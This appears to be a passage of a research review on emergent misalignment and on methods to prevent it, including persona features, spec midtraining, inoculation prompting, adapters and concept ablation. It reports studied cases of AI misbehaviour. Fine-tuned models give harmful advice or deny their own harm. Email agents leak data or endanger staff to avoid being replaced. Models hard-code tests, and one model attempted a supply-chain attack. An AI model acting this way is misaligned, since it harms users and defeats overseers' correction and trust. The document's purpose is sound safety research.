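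The removal result bears more directly on fine-tuning, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, so there was nothing to spread. The score for how well it had learned this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the persona, in which case no intervention could remove one without the other. An accumulation account can also explain the result, since blocking whatever the network needs to learn the task would prevent the side effects too.

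The random subspace is also a weak control. It has the same number of dimensions, but Nadaf didn't check that it carries as much of the model's normal activity, so deleting it may be a much milder intervention. Nadaf tested one alternative explanation, that the removal damaged the model's representation of the Assistant, which partly overlaps with the subspace. Removing only the part of the subspace at right angles to the Assistant direction still reduced misalignment to 0%. But Nadaf can't rule out that the removal took away the model's ability to represent any bad character.

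### Weights and the shape of the loss

Removing the subspace from the activations prevents misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradient does not. The gradient intervention stops training from changing how two kinds of weight matrices map their inputs onto the subspace. The model still learned most of the narrow behaviour, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.90, and became just as misaligned. The matrices can still produce more activity along the subspace if earlier layers give them different inputs. Nadaf concludes that fine-tuning changes weights elsewhere, which then activate the subspace. The comparison isn't exact, because the activation experiments trained seven kinds of matrices rather than two.

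Nadaf also tested a stronger version of the inference account, which predicts a flat direction in the loss. If changing the assumed speaker barely worsened the model's other predictions, that would explain why fine-tuning changes it so easily. Near a minimum, a small movement $\delta$ increases the loss roughly in proportion to $|\delta|^p$, where $p$ is 2 for an ordinary minimum and larger along a flat direction. Nadaf measured $p = 2.00$ along both the persona directions and random ones, using a method that correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial flat direction.

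The weight directions that harmful fine-tunes share have about seven times the total curvature of random ones, so moving along them carries an unusually large penalty. This rules out the flat direction but not the inference account as a whole, since making the training answers much more probable can still outweigh the penalty.

### Spreading the same data over four subjects

To test the prediction about more subjects, Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data at about 230,000 tokens and divided it among four subjects. Training on the mixture raised the average log-probability of the harmful answers by 128.2. Training a separate model on each part and adding up their weight changes raised it by 115.6. The inference account predicts that the mixture would have the larger effect.

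But a mixture of harmless data from four subjects raised it by 115.2, so only about a tenth of the effect comes from the data being bad. The advantage over the combined separate models also reversed when Nadaf used the full margin, which also counts the harmless answers. In free conversation, the model trained on four subjects gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one subject, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable. A model trained on just code and finance gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time. These results favour the inference account only slightly.

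### Where the representation comes from

All of Nadaf's experiments used one model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. The model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so the subspace could come from that training rather than from pretraining.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, provide some evidence that such representations come from pretraining. They looked for directions for four traits, including evil, in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. A purely pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they had it continue stories about characters, such as a man named Alex who intends harm and finds a neighbour's wallet. They then computed the average difference in activations between text that showed each trait and text that showed its opposite.

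Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these to the activations of the finished chat model made it show the trait, although the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely any effect even at the end of pretraining. So a model can represent an evil character long before anyone trains it to play an Assistant. They didn't test whether harmful fine-tuning uses these directions, and they studied a different model from Nadaf's.

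### Persona features in GPT-4o

Nadaf chose the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers in advance, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for whatever harmful fine-tuning had changed. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, then measured which features became more active after GPT-4o learned to give incorrect answers. They strengthened each of 1,000 candidate features in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving the answers mostly coherent.

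The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen laughing about attacks on civilians and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely for those trained on insecure code but less for those trained on bad legal advice. In the main experiments, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

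The feature also became more active when as little as 5% of the training answers were incorrect, but misaligned behaviour didn't appear until the share reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. We'd expect this if training gradually strengthens a persona that affects behaviour only once it is strong enough.

A small amount of good data can reverse the change. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0% in a model trained on insecure code. A similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So retraining can reduce the broad harm without reducing the narrow habit as much, which Nadaf's removal experiment couldn't show. This fits a persona account well, because correct health advice is evidence of a better speaker but contains little information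 about how to write secure code.

Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal actions but not to make more factual errors, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong answers mostly activated sarcasm features, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong ones activated a feature for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by strengthening any single feature. If these features are personas, harmful training strengthens a mixture of them, and the mixture depends on the data.

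### Steering open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which led to misaligned answers 16.7% to 35% of the time. They selected 126 features whose descriptions suggested traits such as manipulation or sarcasm.

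About a fifth of these features caused misalignment when strengthened. The most powerful one, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil character. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also strengthened random features from the same pool, which contained the features that fine-tuning had activated most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the effect depends on what the feature represents.

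The features did not all represent the same harmful persona. In Gemma 2 9B, one led the model to express a desire to be worshipped, another to lecture about how men and women should behave, and a third to produce rhetoric about collective action. The increase in a feature's activity after fine-tuning did not predict how much harm the feature caused when strengthened. In two of the models, suppressing the feature that caused the most misalignment didn't reliably repair the fine-tuned versions. A feature can therefore be sufficient for broad harm even if fine-tuning didn't mainly rely on it, and Nadaf's injection experiment can't exclude this possibility.

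### Documents that activate the features

If the model learned these personas during pretraining, text about similar characters might bring them out again. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found text featuring fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces, and turned these documents into training examples in two ways.

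For the first set, one language model wrote a question to suit each document, and another cleaned up the document while keeping its content and tone. Training on these mostly human-written answers raised the misalignment rate to at most 4.6%, and the model that reached this rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. For the second set, a language model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Training on these synthetic examples raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of the model's answers incoherent. They also raised misalignment when the documents came from the other Gemma model's features. With random documents as inspiration, the rate in Gemma 3 was only 4.0%, so the subject matter also contributed.

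Both sets paired questions with answers, so the question-and-answer format alone can't explain the difference. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the persona already exists and that training has to connect it to the Assistant. This would fit the earlier finding that harmful advice in a prompt has much less effect when it appears as a document than when it appears as the Assistant's own answer. A less interesting explanation is that web text is so unlike a chatbot's usual answers that training on it mainly makes the model incoherent.

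Wang and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o. Insecure code and bad answers written by people barely activated the toxic persona feature, and having a model lightly rewrite the human data made the fine-tuned models less incoherent.

The search also doesn't show which documents taught the models their personas. Vetter and colleagues searched a public collection because the developers haven't published the pretraining data. And a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. To test whether such documents helped, the researchers would have to add or remove them during pretraining.

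### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models behave consistently across different kinds of situations, as a person with a settled character tends to. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of a safe AI system or of a harmful one fit it better. They also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give.

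| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | Never |
| Security advice | 97% | Never |
| Legal advice | 92% | Never |

The model trained on financial advice recognised 99% of its most harmful answers as its own. The model trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, though it was weaker.

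A persona account can explain both groups. A character who openly enjoys causing harm would admit to it, and one who harms people secretly would deny it. The division also partly follows how the datasets were made. One research group made the financial, medical and sports datasets. The legal and security datasets came from another group, which Vetter and colleagues say filtered out openly harmful answers. The insecure code also contains undisclosed flaws. Perhaps training on hidden harm leads the model to play someone who hides it.

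But nobody predicted this division, and the explanation doesn't fit all of the results. When asked to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three models that chose the safe description gave scores between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, whereas a competent deceiver would have kept its score low. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without changing those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for these two sets of traits were nearly perpendicular in every model's activations. If they are right, these training data don't select a whole character, and we can't safely predict one trait from another.

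### Harm that fades with distance

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Before fine-tuning the model on harmful data, they measured how far its activations for 822 user questions lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored its answers for harm. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the questions by distance, averaged the scores in each group and reported the result for the best layer, which can make the correlation look stronger than it would be for single questions.

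When they instead told models to be evil, harm showed no consistent relation to distance. The accumulation account easily explains the difference, because side effects of training should be largest on inputs the network processes much like the training data. The persona selection model can also fit it, since a question similar to the training data could bring out the bad adviser, while an instruction to be evil applies to every question. The results do count against a complete switch to one evil persona that behaves the same on every subject.

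Li and colleagues also tested the effect of format by rewriting advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average when the examples were in code. They also compared the directions that separate harmful answers from harmless ones in the fine-tuned models. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial training were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Suppressing the insecure-code direction in the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

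This limits what we can conclude from Nadaf, who reported that three separately fine-tuned models had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. Those models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, the same three datasets whose models described themselves as harmful in the consistency study. Models trained on insecure code differed from the others in that study, in the directions Li and colleagues measured, and in the pattern of misbehaviour Wang and colleagues found. There is decent evidence that similar kinds of advice activate a shared persona, but much less that insecure code activates the same one.

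### A weaker ability to play any character

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. The researchers had models from four families play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answer each of 30 questions about morality ten times per character.

After training on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the rating scale much more often. In GPT-4o, the share of such answers rose from 19% to 73%. Training on secure code raised it to 48%, so part of the change comes from fine-tuning on any code. The typical spread between repeated answers in the same role also roughly quadrupled after insecure code, but it grew about two and a half times after secure code too. General knowledge scores didn't clearly fall, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly,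 so a broad loss of ability probably doesn't explain these changes.

The researchers then gave versions of Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many dimensions the resulting activations effectively used. Their measure is the participation ratio, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if one direction carries nearly all of it. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would not change the ratio. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and training on secure code produced less than half of this drop. But averaged over all 94 layers, the change in the ratio differed by only about half a percentage point between the two kinds of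 code. The comparison covers only one training run for each dataset, so it is suggestive at best.

Another result is harder to explain as the selection of a villainous persona. Without role-play, most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings on all the moral themes, including care and fairness, whereas the original models gave low ratings on those two when playing a toxic character. The persona explanation could still hold if the selected character is lying, but then the models that described themselves as safe would also have to be lying.

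Training could both make the Assistant more harmful and blur the differences between characters. The researchers suggest training a model on harmful data while penalising any change in how it answers as other characters. If the Assistant still became broadly harmful, the spread wouldn't depend on this blurring. If it stayed harmless, selection alone would be a poor explanation, unless the penalty had also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

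## Changing what is learned without changing the demonstrations

When two concepts fit the same training data, a developer can add examples that distinguish them, but only after noticing that both fit and finding such examples. The developer can instead leave the demonstrated answers unchanged and either raise the intended concept's prior in the odds formula before fine-tuning, or rewrite the prompts so that the answers are no longer evidence for the unwanted concept. Researchers have tried both, and have also tried blocking the unwanted concept inside the network during training.

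### Two reasons to like cream cheese

A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it. They did this before training the models on demonstrations, so that the documents could affect which concept the models learned from the demonstrations.

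In the simplest test by Li and colleagues, an assistant states its tastes in cheese in a set of chats, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These chats fit an assistant that prefers affordable things, one that prefers American things, or one that has these tastes and no wider value. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the tastes by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats.

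The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents alone might have caused this, since a model trained on a lot of text about valuing affordability may favour cheap things. As a control, Li and colleagues gave other copies the same midtraining and general instruction training, but no cheese chats. These copies moved less towards the value in their spec than the copies that also had the chats. But the chats alone might also push any model towards cheap or American things.

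Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated these possibilities by training all four combinations. Let $T$ be how strongly a model expresses the value, with subscripts for midtraining ($M$), cheese chats ($C$), both or neither ($0$). The documents change what the model learns from the chats only if the chats have a larger effect after midtraining than without it:

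$$(T_{MC} - T_M) - (T_C - T_0) > 0$$

They calculated the left-hand side for six models. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Only Gemma and Granite show the effect for both values, and Gemma's second interval barely excludes zero. OLMo's positive interaction can be misleading, because the chats lowered pro-American answers even in the copy trained on the documents. The interaction is positive only because the chats lowered those answers more in the copy that was not trained on the documents.

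This was an approximate reproduction with one training run per condition, so the individual numbers are uncertain. Still, there is stronger evidence that documents shift a model's values directly than that they determine what the model infers from ambiguous chats.

### Agents that may be replaced

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a safety problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking company information or putting an employee in danger. The spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning data are single question-and-answer exchanges, so the tests are very different from the training.

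| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruction training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on spec-aligned answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the baseline. It follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about its rules before answering. Midtraining improved on the baseline far more for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3, where the baseline had already removed most of the problem.

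Li and colleagues then kept the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Midtraining helped at every size. With it, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth when the answers had no written reasoning and a tenth when they did. But with the most data and written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining, and both versions took almost no misaligned actions. That could mean midtraining stops helping once there is enough fine-tuning, or that the test was too easy to show a difference.

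They also varied what the spec contained. One version stated five rules without explanation, another added the reasons behind each rule, and a third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misaligned actions compared with the bare rules. Reasons helped more than subrules with one failure, in which models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

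### A few hundred contrary examples

If midtraining works by raising a prior, enough contrary evidence should overcome it. Baines and colleagues measured how much it takes in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter of fairness rules that never mentions cost, or choose the cheapest crews. They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 8,192 assignments, for which both motives give the same answer.

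In test cases where the two motives conflicted, the copy midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the ambiguous examples with examples of the opposite motive reduced these rates to 13% and 46%.

Baines and colleagues were surprised that so little data could override so much midtraining, but the Bayesian account makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they provide no evidence for the charter, and the 164 need only outweigh the prior.

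The agent experiment had a similar weakness. When Baines and colleagues repeated it with Qwen2.5, the midtrained model took misaligned actions 6% of the time. This rose to 31% when 2% of the fine-tuning data (about 200 examples) had contrary answers, and to 67%, the original model's rate, when 20% did. Midtraining still helped at 2%, where the model without it reached 65%. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers were contrary.

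Developers also hope that midtraining will teach behaviour that the demonstrations never show. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two clauses but included no worked cases.

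Midtraining also had a weaker effect when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning. In another Gemma model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and by 8 with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew. The model evidently could retrieve the concept but chose according to the other one.

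### Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind tried to instill a list of positive traits in Gemini 3 Flash by training it on documents about Gemini and chats that demonstrate the traits. The researchers tested knowledge of the traits with abstract questions, such as what three important values are. The early midtrained models named more of the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

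The researchers spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining before getting a positive result, and their attempts often severely damaged the model's abilities. Midtraining worked better when they started from a purely pretrained model, possibly because midtraining a chat model had erased skills such as calling tools. It then improved results on most of the safety tests. Fine-tuning on chats alone improved results on all of them, and midtraining often added to that benefit.

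In one early attempt, the researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every training example paired an unclear request with a sensible question. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. The researchers' general explanation is that a model trained on too much data of the form "if X then Y" learns "always Y".

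"Do Y when X" and "always do Y" are rival concepts. If X holds in every example, both rules predict every answer, and "always do Y" is simpler because the model doesn't have to check for X. The researchers think their later documents worked better partly because those documents explained when a trait should give way to something else. The researchers also mixed in ordinary chats, which include clear questions with direct answers. They didn't test each change separately, so we don't know which mattered most.

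### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts instead of the prior. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model picked up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training prompt, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite result. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered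 in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. We can see why from the loss. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to the answer's score before conversion to a probability (its logit) is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

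Suppose the chance of answering in Spanish is 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The push towards capitals stays just as strong, because nothing in the prompt makes capitals more likely.

The same idea accounts for the classroom version of the insecure code, in which a teacher's request explains the flaws. Tan and colleagues found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, though the model still learned to write such code. The prompt also worked on a dataset of odd tastes, such as enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the prompt, that dataset had made the model broadly misaligned even though none of its answers were harmful.

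The meaning of the instruction matters. A placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but didn't mention flawed code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which is consistent with the instruction acting through what the model already associates with it. A matching test with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

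#### Which instructions work

Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings. In the first, every training example was a program that passed the one visible test by hard-coding the expected value. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the trained models cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four instructions, a Qwen 2 model solved more problems than it had before training. That model had only been pretrained, so it could presumably still learn format and syntax from the cheating programs.

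They also found that instructions tend to inoculate better if they bring out more of the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating in a Mixtral model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a false link between a restaurant's ambience and its rating. There were exceptions. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training, yet they still worked as inoculations. This is hard to explain if an instruction has to make the cheating unsurprising, unless the instructions raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in the answers.

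Some evidence also comes from large-scale training. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting led to 75–90% less emergent misalignment from cheating in production reinforcement learning.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A model trained this way may have learned to behave badly only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and found it both after inoculation and after mixing harmful data with harmless data. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. The model gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

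In a more extreme case, they trained a model on 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions used an unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data. Nine of ten trained models called themselves Hitler nearly every time with the instruction and almost never without it.

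Other instructions, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", had the same effect to varying degrees. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. After a different inoculation, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, only instructions very close to the original brought the persona back.

The cause may be another pair of rival concepts. If every example of the bad behaviour comes with the same instruction, the data fit both "do this when asked to" and "do this whenever the instruction looks like this one". No training example shows what to do when an instruction has similar words but a different meaning.

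Later training on harmless conversations reduced the problem without fully removing it. After 10,000 such conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

Training a model on its own answers also helped, at least for GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues asked it for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same request. Afterward, the exact request brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on another model's wrong answers. Similar or opposite requests no longer had any effect. The method didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B. These results matter for reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own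 answers.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives a way to estimate which prompts are likely to revive a behaviour after inoculated training. In two Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that revived it most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during that training. Similarity of internal state predicted the revival better than similarity of wording or meaning did, although the paper doesn't show that similar states cause it.

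*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a remedy that in effect uses examples to disambiguate the instruction. Examples that show the unwanted trait get the inoculation instruction. Clean examples get neutral instructions, unrelated statements or negations of the inoculation, which shows that similar wording doesn't call for the trait. The paper reports that this narrows the set of prompts that bring the trait back.

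An invented word might avoid the problem, since ordinary prompts wouldn't contain it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried this with a made-up token for a quarantined environment. The score for misaligned behaviour in familiar situations was 0.21 under the default prompt, but rose to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine and to 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. The model had apparently connected the new token with ordinary words of similar meaning.

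### Inoculation adapters

If the trigger is something in the prompt, one solution is to take the inoculation out of the prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, put it in the weights instead:

1. They fine-tune a LoRA correction, $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$, on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second correction, $\Delta_{\text{task}}$, on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
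3. They discard the first correction and keep the second.

The weights during and after the second round of training are therefore

$$W_{\text{train}} = W_0 + \Delta_{\text{bad}} + \Delta_{\text{task}}, \qquad W_{\text{deployed}} = W_0 + \Delta_{\text{task}}$$

The first correction already produces the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second less toward learning it. In one experiment, the wanted trait was speaking French and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment from reckless advice about extreme sports. The adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model spoke French about as often with either method.

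Across nine experiments and five model families, the adapters suppressed unwanted traits strongly but lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants with trainable gates, which control how strongly the first correction acts on each token, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed unwanted traits less. The adapters did better on average than all the alternatives, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell by how much.

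The adapter's advantage is clearer when the model can't follow an inoculation instruction. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher that the model couldn't write on request. Inoculating the model by asking for the cipher therefore didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in training.

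Riché and colleagues also looked for prompts that brought the traits back, such as negations of the inoculation instruction. They found many for inoculation prompting and none for the basic adapter in three experiments, though the gated variants had some. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers. This is what we'd expect if the bad behaviour becomes tied to the inoculation, since the adapter is removed before anyone uses the model.

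In one of their controls, an adapter trained on an unrelated trait also somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, whereas a random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. With all these methods, some of the apparent suppression may therefore come from using the model under different conditions from those in training, whatever the inoculation was about. Tan's placebo instruction suggests that this isn't the main explanation for the suppression seen with insecure code.

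### Removing a concept during training

In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues took the opposite approach with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the unwanted concept during training instead of supplying it. The developer first finds directions in the model's activations that represent the concept. During fine-tuning, the developer removes the activations' components along those directions, as in Nadaf's removal experiment. The removal applies both when the model computes its answer and when the training algorithm computes the weight updates. A change that only increased activity along the removed directions would not affect the answer, so training does not favor it, and the model has to fit the demonstrations in some other way. After fine-tuning, the developer stops removing the directions.

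In Bayesian terms, this roughly removes one concept from the list of hypotheses, which works only if another concept fits the data. In Nadaf's experiment, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on. That would be a serious drawback for a developer who wants the model to learn something from the data.

The choice of directions also matters, because a direction found in one case may be the wrong one to suppress in another. Suppressing the direction from insecure code made an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

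Riché and colleagues found that concept ablation was worse on average than their adapters at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting on traits that the model couldn't produce on request. This is only moderate evidence against concept ablation, because they ran their own implementation of a competing method.

### What the developer has to know in advance

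| Method | What it requires before training | Main weakness in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model spec midtraining | The intended value and the reasons for it, in many documents | A few hundred contrary examples can outweigh it |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait, preferably one the model can act out | Related prompts can bring the trait back |
| Inoculation adapter | A separate dataset that shows the unwanted trait | The model loses some of the wanted trait |
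| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Directions that represent the unwanted concept | It may remove something the task needs |

Only midtraining lets the developer describe what they want without naming the rival concepts. It therefore suits cases with too many rivals to list, but it relies on the fine-tuning data not favouring any of them. The other three methods require the developer to identify the unwanted concept first, so they can't help with a problem that nobody has thought of.

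The description can be general, though. The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction reduced misalignment from three very different datasets. Tan and colleagues weakened the effect of a hidden trigger without knowing what it was, by saying that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". The adapters worked about as well when their training data came from a different source than the task data, so one adapter might work for several tasks. When Wichers and colleagues added inoculation instructions to clean data, the models performed about as well on the tasks, although in one case they became worse at following instructions. A developer could therefore inoculate against a trait without being sure that the data teaches it.

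It can still be hard to tell which datasets might make a model misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two content filters on their datasets of false facts, including some datasets that had made models misaligned. The filters flagged at most 2.2% of each dataset, compared with 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

Google DeepMind's team built a tool for finding unintended patterns in training data. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features, and another pass counts how often each one appears. The tool found that many answers in the data began by validating the user's feelings, which the researchers suspected made the trained model more likely to confirm a user's delusions. Removing those examples reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the trained model's answers, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before.

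## Behavioural tests of which value was learned

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on sales chats in which the honest recommendation is always the one that earns the company the most. The assistant could have learned either honesty or raising revenue from these chats. To find out which, the company has to look at what the assistant recommends when the cheapest product is the best one for the customer.

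A model has learned one value rather than another if it follows that value when the two would lead to different choices. It should do so in domains the training data didn't cover, such as hotel bookings or medical advice, and under pressure, such as when a manager demands higher sales. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who saw values as standards that guide action and are most apparent under challenge.

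A model can state a value without following it. The midtrained Gemma models that quoted a fairness charter and then picked the cheaper crew are one example. In a more serious case, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

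A model can also learn that its developers expect honesty, and be honest only when it detects signs that they are watching. A test that relies on the model's own description of its values can't detect this, and neither can one that the model easily identifies as a test.

### The method

A conflict scenario is a test case in which two values recommend different actions. Using such scenarios to find out which value a model learned takes four steps:

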